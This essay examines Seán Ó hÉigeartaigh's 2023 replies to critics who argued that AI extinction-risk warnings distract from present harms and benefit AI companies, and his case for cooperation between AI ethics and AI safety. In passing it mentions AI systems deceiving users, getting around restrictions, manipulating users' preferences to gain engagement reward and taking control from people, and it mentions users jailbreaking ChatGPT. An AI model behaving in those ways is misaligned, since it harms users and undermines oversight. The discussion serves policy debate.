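# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's replies in 2023 to the claim that talk of AI extinction risk distracts from present harms

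## What the critics claimed in 2023

In the spring of 2023, several of the best-known AI researchers publicly warned that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Other researchers argued that these warnings were themselves harmful because they drew attention away from the damage AI systems were already doing and suited the companies that sell those systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, responded to these objections several times that year. He thought people worried about either kind of harm wanted many of the same policies and should work together.

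The dispute was roughly between two research communities. "AI ethics" here means the researchers concerned mainly with present harms (discrimination, surveillance, misinformation, exploited labour) and with who holds power over AI. "AI safety" means those concerned mainly with severe risks from more capable systems that don't exist yet, including existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe).

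Ó hÉigeartaigh came to the debate from the AI safety side. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he helped to set up, he has worked on the long-term effects of AI since 2011, and he was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two centres, according to his Centre for Science and Policy profile, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He is also listed as a signatory of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which provoked much of the criticism.

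### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signers called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not quickly agree on one (letter reprinted by Daily Nous in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed.

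The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models, but four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to the surrounding "fearmongering and AI hype", which they said steered discussion towards the risks of imagined digital minds, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarised their argument that harm comes from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and that regulators should target opacity and exploitative labour practices.

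Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, announced in early May that he was leaving Google. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton told PBS that plenty of people were already talking about bias and discrimination. He wanted to talk about a different risk, superintelligent AI taking control from people. He didn't support the pause proposed in the March letter, calling it "utterly unrealistic" in remarks that Fortune (2023) carried, but he thought the danger was close enough to deserve a lot of resources straight away.

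On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but leaders from Meta had not. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the release that governments and the industry should address the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks such as misinformation. The critics doubted that the public and lawmakers could attend to both.

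### The distraction claim

The distraction claim is that attention to extinction risk from AI reduces the attention, money or regulation that goes to present harms. Spelled out, it runs something like this:

1. There is only so much attention, research money and legislative time to spend on AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of it.
3. Some of that share would otherwise have gone to present harms.
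4. So present harms get less than they would have got.

Critics seldom stated the premise that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, though their conclusion doesn't follow without it. Such talk might instead take attention from celebrity news, or bring new people and money into AI policy as a whole.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest defence of the distraction claim in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass a limited number of laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public attention tends to concentrate on the same few issues. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so the industry is not united on this question.

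Richards and colleagues also argued that regulations designed with superintelligence in mind may fit present problems badly. Limits on the open release of models make sense if the fear is an autonomous AI loose on the internet, but they could hinder efforts to make AI systems transparent or prevent monopolies. If so, talk of extinction can do harm even when there is enough attention for both extinction risk and present harms. Richards and colleagues objected to ranking AI extinction risk with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but they did not want research on existential risk to stop.

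Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote *No need to wait for the future* in reaction to Hinton. They said that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention" from dangers that are already here. Their examples were recruitment software that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men, and the plausible wrong answers from ChatGPT that led the programmers' site Stack Overflow to ban its output. They asserted this without trying to measure it, and they did not accuse anyone of wanting to divert attention.

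In a blog post that The Journal quoted on the day of the CAIS statement, Bender had written that puff pieces about Silicon Valley made present problems harder to solve "by refocusing attention on strawman problems". That, too, is a claim about effects, but three years later she came closer to alleging a purpose. She told the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" so that nobody would mind the environmental destruction and the exploited labour. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab reported the remark in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

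Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, attacked Hinton's motives from the start. She had worked at Google, where she organised colleagues against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said his alarm was "distracting us", above all from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology and decide whom it serves. She was angry that Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about AI's harms to marginalised people. Whittaker took Hinton's remark as that of a rich man with investments in AI start-ups, untouched by present harms and afraid of losing his place at the top. The interview offers little evidence for this allegation of self-interest beyond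 Hinton's failure to support colleagues who had protested earlier. Hinton had, after all, just left Google, and he told PBS that he could now speak without considering the effect on the company.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued mainly from urgency. If the CAIS signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they believed that such systems were further off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, which Lazar and colleagues thought more likely, then harms already under way should come first. This argument overlooks that a danger ten years off may take ten years to prepare for, but their recommendations allowed for such preparation. They thought extreme risks belonged in the conversation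 as long as they didn't dominate it, and that new institutions should reduce existing risks while leaving society better prepared for new ones.

### The industry-interest claim

The industry-interest claim is that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, whether or not the speakers intend it, by changing how investors, lawmakers or the public behave. Critics had several different benefits in mind, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

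Critics argued that talk of extinction risk benefits AI companies partly by making their products look powerful, which attracts investment. The editors of *Nature* made this point in June 2023, in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry (quoted in Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), they also feared that it would feed a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

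Huw Price, a philosopher, read the editorial as an attack on scientists' motives. That seems fair for one phrase, "a magician's sleight of hand", since magicians mean to misdirect. But the sentence about the advantage to tech firms could be true even if every signatory were sincere. Price signed the CAIS statement himself and is a former academic director of CSER.

A company may also gain if lawmakers look to the future and leave its current products alone. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, argued this a week after the CAIS statement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023). She wrote that warnings about a danger that has not arrived create urgency and cannot be disproved, which gives them "some strategic value" to people with money in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently suggested that new European rules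 might force the company out of Europe. Those rules dealt with present-day issues of copyright, privacy and police use of AI. Altman then signed the statement about extinction, and Burrell called the timing "perhaps not a coincidence". This comes close to alleging intent, but the timing is the only evidence, and it can't explain why hundreds of academics signed the same statement.

Swoboda and colleagues report that Gebru called the talk of existential threat a diversion tactic by people who had themselves invested heavily in AI companies. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the March letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. In that remark, Mitchell says who benefits but not what anyone intended.

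The remaining gain is from regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Lazar and colleagues suspected something like it. They wrote that industry leaders who called for rules on future rogue systems had "proposed interventions that would further cement their power". They did not say how, but the usual mechanism is cost. A licence or a long safety audit is a small expense for a company worth billions and may be out of reach for a start-up. In a June interview carried by Malay Mail (2023), Whittaker similarly warned that the tech industry risked having too much influence over efforts to regulate it. She wanted the people most at risk of harm to make the demands.

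Wanting weak regulation is different from wanting expensive regulation. A firm might want both, with light rules for the products it sells now and heavy rules for models that only it and a few rivals can afford to build. But a critic who means this has to say so and show that the proposed rules would work that way.

### Where the two claims come apart

Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom, Risto Uuk, works for FLI) later rebuilt the critics' case as a formal argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts from the harms of today because it increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems. The gains to industry are now premises for the conclusion that such talk distracts, which shows how easily the two claims can be combined. Swoboda and colleagues questioned this inference,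 arguing that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another.

Talk of extinction could benefit AI companies without distracting from present harms, or distract from those harms without benefiting the companies. For example, it might double investment in AI companies while legislators keep writing rules about facial recognition and biased hiring at the same pace as before. Or university centres with no commercial ties might absorb grants and newspaper columns that would have gone to audits of biased software, without any company making money from it. The March letter is close to a real example of the second case, since a six-month halt would have been very expensive for the leading laboratories, and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors still thought the letter steered discussion the wrong way.

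Neither claim bears on whether the risk is real, but several critics also disputed the risk itself. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". Mittelstadt and Wachter did not think AI was on a path to surpassing human intelligence, and Richards and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

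These judgements are implicit in the word "distraction". Moving attention from a smaller problem to a bigger one is not a distraction, so a critic who uses the word has already decided that extinction is the less probable or the less urgent of the two. Price objected that anyone who decides this should be very sure, because wrongly dismissing a risk to eight billion people would do far more harm than wrongly heeding it. He suggested the record of commercial aviation, which he put at about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude ceiling on acceptable risk. The critics can answer that heeding the risk also does harm, and that people whom a biased system turns down for a job are suffering that harm now. But that answer assumes that attention moved away from those people.

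## The argument that both groups want many of the same things

Ó hÉigeartaigh's replies in 2023 built on *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a short paper he wrote in 2019 with Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge. They described much the same divide between AI ethics and AI safety, using the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They thought it was a mistake to see the two sides as disconnected.

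They gave each side a reason to take the other's work seriously. People worried about the long term should look at the short term because the research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect what happens later. For example, a regulator that starts out inspecting hiring software may be the only regulator when a far more capable system arrives. People worried about the short term could use the other side's forecasts and contingency planning.

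The first reason is stronger because it gives AI safety researchers a stake in getting today's rules right even if they care only about extinction. The second offers AI ethics researchers help they may not want, since anyone who thinks the forecasts are hype has no use for them. Ó hÉigeartaigh went on to argue in 2023 that the two communities want the same laws, but neither reason shows this.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are outdated. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, proposed dropping them in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He noted that in 2020 and 2021 timelines (estimates of how long it will be until AI could pose an existential risk) were still mostly decades, but by 2024 many had shrunk to single-digit years. If the shorter estimates are right, the 2019 argument gets stronger, because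 the rules lawmakers write now will be the ones in force when AI could pose that risk.

Others had already tried to reconcile the two groups. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, wanted "presentists" and "futurists" to stop arguing over whether to focus on near-term or long-term AI. He thought the division that mattered was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical outcome while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2023 argument takes the same form.

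### The forum thread of September 2023

He made the case in a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it funds much of the work on AI safety. On 15 September, in *James Herbert's Quick takes*, Herbert (2023) wrote that Politico had just published "a fairly negative article about EA and UK politics". Herbert, who worked for EA Netherlands, worried that the movement had relied too much on an "inside game" of influencing policy from within, and thought it might be wrong to try to guide society without wider participation.

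A commenter, joshcmorrison, replied that EAs working on AI should help AI ethics researchers achieve their goals, since most of the criticism came from those researchers. Another, David Mathers, asked what a good shared goal would be, given how hostile some prominent critics were. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts as Sean_o_h, answered that some but not all were hostile, and that AI ethics had internal divisions at least as deep as EA's. He suggested "external oversight over the power of big tech" as a shared goal.

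As evidence, he linked to a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, which he called one of the leading AI ethics organisations. He said the brief could almost as easily have come from an organisation like GovAI, a research centre on the AI safety side. The brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), was about the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. The European Commission's first proposal had sorted AI systems by what people use them for, which left it unclear how to treat a model that customers can adapt to almost anything. The brief, whose lead authors included Timnit Gebru, according to the AI Now Institute, argued that such models carry serious risks and that the Act must not exempt them. According to Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), it called for rules covering the whole life of the product, including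 its original development, and for making developers answer for their data and design choices.

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the comparison with GovAI only one sentence, but the Future of Life Institute (2023) would have been a better example. In July 2023 the institute, whose pause letter Gebru had rejected that spring, published its own recommendations on the Act. It also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models, and it devoted a section to third-party conformity assessments, in which someone other than the maker checks that a product meets the rules. So two groups that had quarrelled in public over the letter were lobbying the same legislators for similar rules on the same systems.

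That is good evidence for his claim about shared goals, but weaker evidence that the two groups needed to work together, because they had arrived at these demands separately. An alliance might still have helped, since a company that opposes a rule can more easily resist two small groups that denounce each other than one larger group.

### A paper written for the other community

His favourite recent example of cooperation was *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote for FAccT, the main research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. One of its 22 authors, John Burden, worked at CSER, the centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to run. The paper starts from something AI ethics researchers already did, which was to anticipate harms instead of waiting for them, and applies it to systems that act with less and less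 human direction. It treats agency as a matter of degree and ties it to four characteristics:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
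- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

A search engine scores low on most of these, because the user has to type the queries, pick the papers and write the text. A system that takes a topic and compiles the literature review itself scores higher.

Many of the harms that Chan and colleagues expected from such systems were familiar at FAccT. They discussed the concentration of power, and evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped push up rents across the United States. They also discussed "collective disempowerment", in which communities lose the capacity to decide how to govern themselves. AI safety researchers fear something similar, but Chan and colleagues reached this concern through the AI ethics literature on power, without mentioning superintelligence.

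They also answered an objection AI ethics researchers often make, that calling a system an agent absolves its makers of responsibility. They pointed out that the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and nobody takes this to mean that employees aren't agents. They agreed with Bender and others that researchers shouldn't oversell what models can do, but thought that underselling them was dangerous too, because it leaves people unprepared.

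Like the AI Now brief, the paper objected to the Act's focus on uses. Chan and colleagues complained that neither the European nor the British plans covered the development of agentic systems, which was "effectively unregulated". This point of agreement is more specific than "oversight of big tech", and I think it is more useful for Ó hÉigeartaigh's case because a legislator could act on it.

His other examples were his own papers with Cave, a new project on the global politics of AI by Haydn Belfield and Kerry McInerney, and online exchanges between Jess Whittlestone, from the AI safety side, and Seth Lazar, whose article with Howard and Narayanan had put existing harms first. All but the last involved people at Cambridge, where research centres from both groups are in close contact. These examples show that cooperation is possible there, but perhaps don't show much about how easy it would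 be elsewhere.

### How one inspection could serve both

Outside evaluation is probably the easiest form of external oversight to picture. A law could require companies to let outside evaluators examine every new general-purpose model before release and again once people are using it. Whichever harm they were looking for, the evaluators would need access to the model, records of how the company trained it, and a regulator willing to act on what they found.

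An AI ethics researcher could then give the model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the ratings change. An AI safety researcher could give it a goal and some tools and see whether it deceives its users or gets around its restrictions. Both researchers need the same right of access to the model, and neither has it while companies choose who tests their models.

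Sometimes one test would serve both groups. Chan and colleagues noted that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for results and works out for itself how to get more reward. A system rewarded for keeping people engaged over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want or believe. People in AI ethics would see this as a large company manipulating the public, while people in AI safety would see it as an early and fairly mild case of a machine pursuing a goal by means that nobody chose. Measuring how far a feed had shifted its users' preferences would give both groups information they wanted, although Chan and colleagues said that how to do this in real systems was still an open problem.

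One objection is that the two groups would disagree about the tests. The AI Now brief itself warned against "narrow methods of evaluation" that could end in "a superficial checkbox exercise", and asked for wide consultation with civil society and researchers outside the industry (quoted in HOLO's *AI Experts Release EU Policy Brief* (2023)). A company might pass a long list of tests for dangerous capabilities and still sell a model that discriminates. And if the evaluators have a fixed budget, spending more time on one kind of test leaves less for the other, so the distraction claim would apply to their work too.

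Ó hÉigeartaigh did not discuss this in the thread. He could have replied that there is no budget to fight over until a law creates the evaluators, and that both groups are better off sharing an inspectorate than having none. That seems right to me, but it means the groups agree that there should be inspections and may still disagree about much of what to inspect for.

### Whether the rules would suit the companies

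People who take extinction risk seriously keep asking for rules that would constrain the AI companies, which is odd if talk of extinction serves those companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's comments imply this answer to the industry-interest claim, though he didn't make it formally. On 17 September he wrote that existential risk from AI was turning from a "weird idea that some academics and oddballs buy into" into a motive for serious policy. He mentioned licensing, limits on open-sourcing models, external oversight bodies and the monitoring of computing power. He therefore expected more criticism, from more prominent places. Some would come from people who saw the measures as a threat to their own work, and some from people who thought that misguided people were steering policy.

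This counters one version of the industry-interest claim, the suggestion by critics such as Burrell that talk of a distant danger helps companies avoid regulation now. If Ó hÉigeartaigh was right, such talk was making regulation more likely by September 2023.

This argument works less well against the charge of regulatory capture, because the measures Ó hÉigeartaigh listed would affect companies very differently, and not only through the cost of a licence. Limits on open-sourcing would hurt Meta, which gives models away, and might please rivals that don't. Monitoring computing power would mainly burden the companies that use the most of it, as would outside inspection if it applied only to the largest models. He listed these measures as things that might happen, and external oversight is the only one he recommends in the thread. It is also one of the harder ones for companies to exploit,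 provided they don't choose the overseers.

The reply also doesn't address the point that sincere talk can still have commercial value. A researcher can honestly want strict rules and still be paid because their views suit Silicon Valley. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that works mainly on current problems with AI, later made a version of this point about effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. It thinks long-term risks deserve attention, but says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that these two schools of thought have drawn powerful supporters and "outsized resources" because they fit so well with Silicon Valley's ambitions.

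Politico had gone further, writing that EAs broadly believed superintelligent AI "should be pursued at all costs". Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this view was extremely rare in the movement, but he had heard it attributed to EAs several times, including by people he'd have expected to know better. He suggested a survey with several wordings, from "at all costs" to the view that superintelligence is undesirable even with almost no risk of losing control of it. Another commenter, sphor, doubted that a survey would persuade everyone. Some people close to EA did think superintelligent AI was necessary for an amazing future, and the movement had close connections with people in AI.

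The criticism that Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted came at the end of October 2023, when Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group. Its headline warned of conflicts of interest and "the Spectre of Effective Altruism". The Citizens complained that private interests might unduly influence the government's advisers, at the expense of public safety. This is neither a fear for one's own work nor simply a belief that the advisers are misguided, so it doesn't quite fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation, though one article is limited evidence. Mathers, in the same thread, had called concern about EA's ties to the industry totally reasonable and said he shared it.

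### Who would cooperate with whom

The most common objection in the thread was that some critics would never cooperate. The commenter JWS thought that Gebru would never see EA positively and that many in AI ethics believed the two sides were in a zero-sum fight over attention and power. JWS had seen plenty of hostility from AI ethics towards AI safety and none in the other direction, but admitted that this sample was certainly biased. Mathers accepted that AI ethics had many sensible people to work with, but doubted that cooperation would stop articles like Politico's.

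Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed with Mathers. He added that he had the same conversation in reverse with colleagues in AI ethics, because a few of "the most hardcore safety people" would always regard work on justice and bias as a trivial waste of time. He wrote that there was no need to convince everyone, as long as there was a core of cooperative work on the things that benefit from it.

Häggström's experience was a little different. He had planned to describe two camps that each accused the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The AI safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about AI ethicists' actual work. Both accounts may be accurate, because someone who thinks bias research is trivial has little reason to campaign against it and would show that contempt more in conversation than in print.

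Another commenter, Remmelt, objected that AI safety researchers had helped to develop the large general-purpose models and had mixed freely with people in the big laboratories, so critics who thought those models harmful had grounds to blame them. On this view, AI ethics researchers were responding sharply to years of influence that they had never had themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh had stopped posting in the thread by then and did not reply. But Remmelt also expected many communities to agree on restricting how big technology companies use AI to consolidate power, which is nearly the goal that Ó hÉigeartaigh had named. The history gives AI ethics researchers a reason to distrust their potential allies in AI safety, but outside oversight would still be just as useful to them.

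Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, takes the distrust further. According to Häggström, Torres argues that AI safety researchers come from the same family of techno-optimist movements as "accelerationists", who want AI companies free to race ahead. Torres expects the safety researchers to join the race once they think they can control superintelligence. Häggström once found this absurd and still rejects it, but he concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the CAIS statement and kept racing anyway. He would rather see AI ethics and AI safety allied against the accelerationists. To make that easier, he suggests that his own side talk less about future generations, since the longtermist argument isn't needed to justify concern about a danger that might kill people now alive within years.

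Häggström also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who made a more technical case for an alliance in December 2022. Users had quickly found ways to make ChatGPT produce racist slurs and drug recipes that OpenAI had tried to block. Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it had the same problem, which was that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". This goes beyond Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, which relies only on a shared interest in oversight. It also assumes that both groups are mainly worried about control, whereas many in AI ethics worry more about surveillance or underpaid workers, which could continue even if companies had perfect control over their models.

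Some people in the thread wanted to go further than he had. Joshcmorrison suggested taking up the AI demands of the striking Hollywood writers and actors, and mentioned a friend's idea for a Harberger tax on the most advanced models, under which owners would set a price for their model, pay tax on that price and have to sell to anyone who offered it. Mathers doubted that left-wing economics would win over people who thought EAs were racist or authoritarian. Chris Leong asked Ó hÉigeartaigh for a separate post listing ways the two communities could collaborate. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the thread the next day to predict more bad press, but didn't take up the request there.

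## His warning to his own side about crying wolf

Three months before that thread, Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned people who shared his worries in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage*. The forum's list of his posts dates it to 7 June 2023, eight days after the CAIS statement. He praised the people who had raised awareness of AI risk, but feared their efforts "may have been too successful too soon". He thought the public might stop believing in dangerous AI before it arrived if it was still decades away.

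### Why he worried about 2028

His argument starts from his view that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. He relied on intuition rather than a rigorous model, and his estimate roughly matched the 15 to 40 years in a then-recent blog post by Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* shows how forecasters reach estimates like these. It treats the supply of computing power as the main driver of progress and gives a 47% chance of "transformative AI" before 2043. But it mainly forecasts when AI will automate enough work to cause explosive economic growth, and AI that could kill everyone might come earlier or later.

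The public was hearing a more urgent message. Ó hÉigeartaigh's lay colleagues often seemed to think the danger was close, and Hinton had spoken of 5 to 20 years, sometimes without any caveat. Ó hÉigeartaigh couldn't rule out ten years or less, and he thought even a small chance of it justified a lot of work, but he didn't think it was the most likely outcome.

Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought the benefits people expected and the harms that AI ethics researchers described, perhaps in somewhat worse forms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The "2023 furore" now looks a bit silly, and so do the politicians who staked their reputations on it. Yet the most dangerous period is only just beginning, which is when society's leaders most need to act together.

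The dates don't quite fit his argument, because on his own estimate the danger would begin in 2038 at the earliest, ten years after the embarrassment, and a reputation can recover in a decade. The argument works better if the years before the danger matter most, because governments need that time to prepare. He did think so, writing that the technical problem of making AI do what people intend and the political problem of governing it might take all the extra decades to solve.

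Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that people should go on worrying even if nothing terrible has happened by 2028. A critic could also complain that this excuses a failed prediction in advance, and Burrell had objected that nobody can disprove a warning about a danger that has not arrived. But Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his range beforehand. Under that range, nothing terrible should have happened by 2028, but it would count against him if nothing had happened by 2063.

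### The comparison with *The Limits to Growth*

In his imagined 2028, people look back on the warnings as "Limits to Growth all over again". *The Limits to Growth* was a 1972 book written for the Club of Rome, a think tank. It used a computer model called World3 to study how population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another (Herrington, 2022, *The Limits to Growth model*). Many people remember the book as a failed prophecy of doom. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025) still puts the Club of Rome alongside Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted that resources would run out within a few decades.

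The book's claim was more modest. According to *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, its core claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially, and its authors said explicitly that they were not making specific predictions. Ehrlich had told a television interviewer in the late 1960s that the end would come "sometime in the next fifteen years".

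The book still has defenders. Herrington, who sits on a Club of Rome commission, calls the model "still prescient" after 50 years. The same *Notes* mention a 2008 paper by Graham Turner, which found that three decades of data had followed one of the book's scenarios. Greer (2022) complains that most people decided the danger was past "because it had not yet arrived", which is very close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh feared for AI. None of this shows that a collapse is coming, since a model that was right about decades of growth can still be wrong about what follows.

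The comparison illustrates his fear well but is awkward for his advice that people state their uncertainty. The MIT researchers had stated theirs, and half a century later their critics still group them with Ehrlich. Careful wording may not help much if the public remembers only the boldest version of a warning, whoever gave it. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that uncertainty was hard to convey in the media but thought it was important to try.

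One famous book is also thin evidence about how false alarms affect credibility. Harry Law, who writes about the history and governance of AI, discussed the comparison in a blog post that cited Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Ó hÉigeartaigh shared Law's post in the comments and agreed with readers who wanted a deeper historical study of whether past "doomer" predictions had damaged anyone's credibility. He accepted that it was hard to know how much weight his worry deserved without such a study.

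### What he advised and what he conceded

He wanted people who warned about AI to say plainly that nobody knew when it would become dangerous, and that it would quite likely take more than a decade. He also wanted them to explain that the subject couldn't wait, because the danger might come sooner than expected, choices made now would have lasting effects, and the problems needed far more work than they were getting.

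He also told his side not to be triumphal, because they might well lose the public debate again within five years. He urged them to think about what would happen to politicians who had spoken up and later regretted it, and not to assume that everyone now agreed with them. He suspected that most AI researchers still didn't see a serious, imminent danger, and that the "silent majority" mentioned by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was probably real.

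He was probably right about that. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. This is only indirect support, because the question was about one route to AGI and not about risk.

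He also asked his side not to antagonise AI ethics researchers needlessly and to build bridges with them on specific policies, such as outside evaluation, which he raised again in September. One of his reasons was that these researchers were "quite likely to look like the ones who were right in 5 years". Some of them may have found this unflattering, because he was recommending courtesy partly to save his own side from embarrassment. The shared policies are a better reason to cooperate, because they don't depend on who looks right.

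He still conceded a lot to his opponents, because he expected that for years, perhaps decades, the visible harms would be the ones they had described. He also agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that dangerous AI was probably not imminent. They concluded that existing harms should come first, but he thought work on the later danger should start early.

But he did not concede that the risk was unreal, that raising it had been a mistake, or that it distracted from present harms. He thought that such an early push "may well turn out to be necessary". His post is about how a premature warning harms the people who give it and, eventually, everyone they were trying to protect. He didn't discuss there whether it also hurts people whom AI is harming now.

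He seems to have followed his own advice. He told Barfield that even if AGI came much later than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expected, people should plan for it, as they would for a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. He acknowledged that talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" because it resembles science fiction. In a later forum comment about unfair attacks on effective altruism, he recommended behaving with dignity and fairness "even when others aren't", though he admitted that his own replies usually involved some gentle mockery.

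### Would progress keep people worried?

The main objection in the comments was that his picture of 2028 was wrong. One commenter thought that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI in 2033 would be doing impressive things and people would sense that more was coming. Few would then accuse those who gave warnings in 2023 of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this "plausible-to-likely" and "a strong counter-argument".

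Another commenter thought it overwhelmingly likely that people would go on discussing AI. Even if research stalled, the commenter expected personal assistants, AI companions and automated office work to keep people talking about it, unlike nanotechnology, which had faded from view. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself kept overhearing conversations about ChatGPT in cafés and on trains, and relatives who had never mentioned AI suddenly had opinions about it.

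Another commenter gave a good reason to disagree. Impressive AI is also useful, and people who benefit from it every day and see no disaster will conclude that it is safe and say the "doomers" nearly held back something wonderful. This commenter expected that training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer, would keep chatbots well behaved enough for nobody to worry. If visible harms did turn the public against AI, that might lead to limits on selling it while research into more powerful systems continued.

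Someone replied that cases like that of a chatbot that had apparently played a part in a suicide would keep people uneasy. The dissenter answered that unease about something new is not enough to change people's minds about a technology that helps them.

So the objection relies on people treating progress as a warning, and they may not. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave some evidence of this in April 2025, in *Human extinction*, an episode of the London Futurists podcast. He said that some policymakers had tried ChatGPT in January 2023, found it a clever gimmick and not followed its progress since. He wondered whether the lack of any real scare had created "a false sense of complacency". One of the hosts had expected driverless cars to alert everyone to AI's progress, but found that people in San Francisco and Phoenix quickly took them for granted.

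Ó hÉigeartaigh allowed that the counter-argument was strong, but he answered in the comments that most of his advice would have little downside even if timelines were short. Being polite to AI ethics researchers, for example, doesn't slow down anyone's work on extinction risk. The exception was his advice to stress uncertainty, because a hedged warning is weaker, and that could matter a great deal if the danger is five years away. He replied that even people in his own community disagreed widely about timelines. If they really are unsure, hedging also represents their views honestly.

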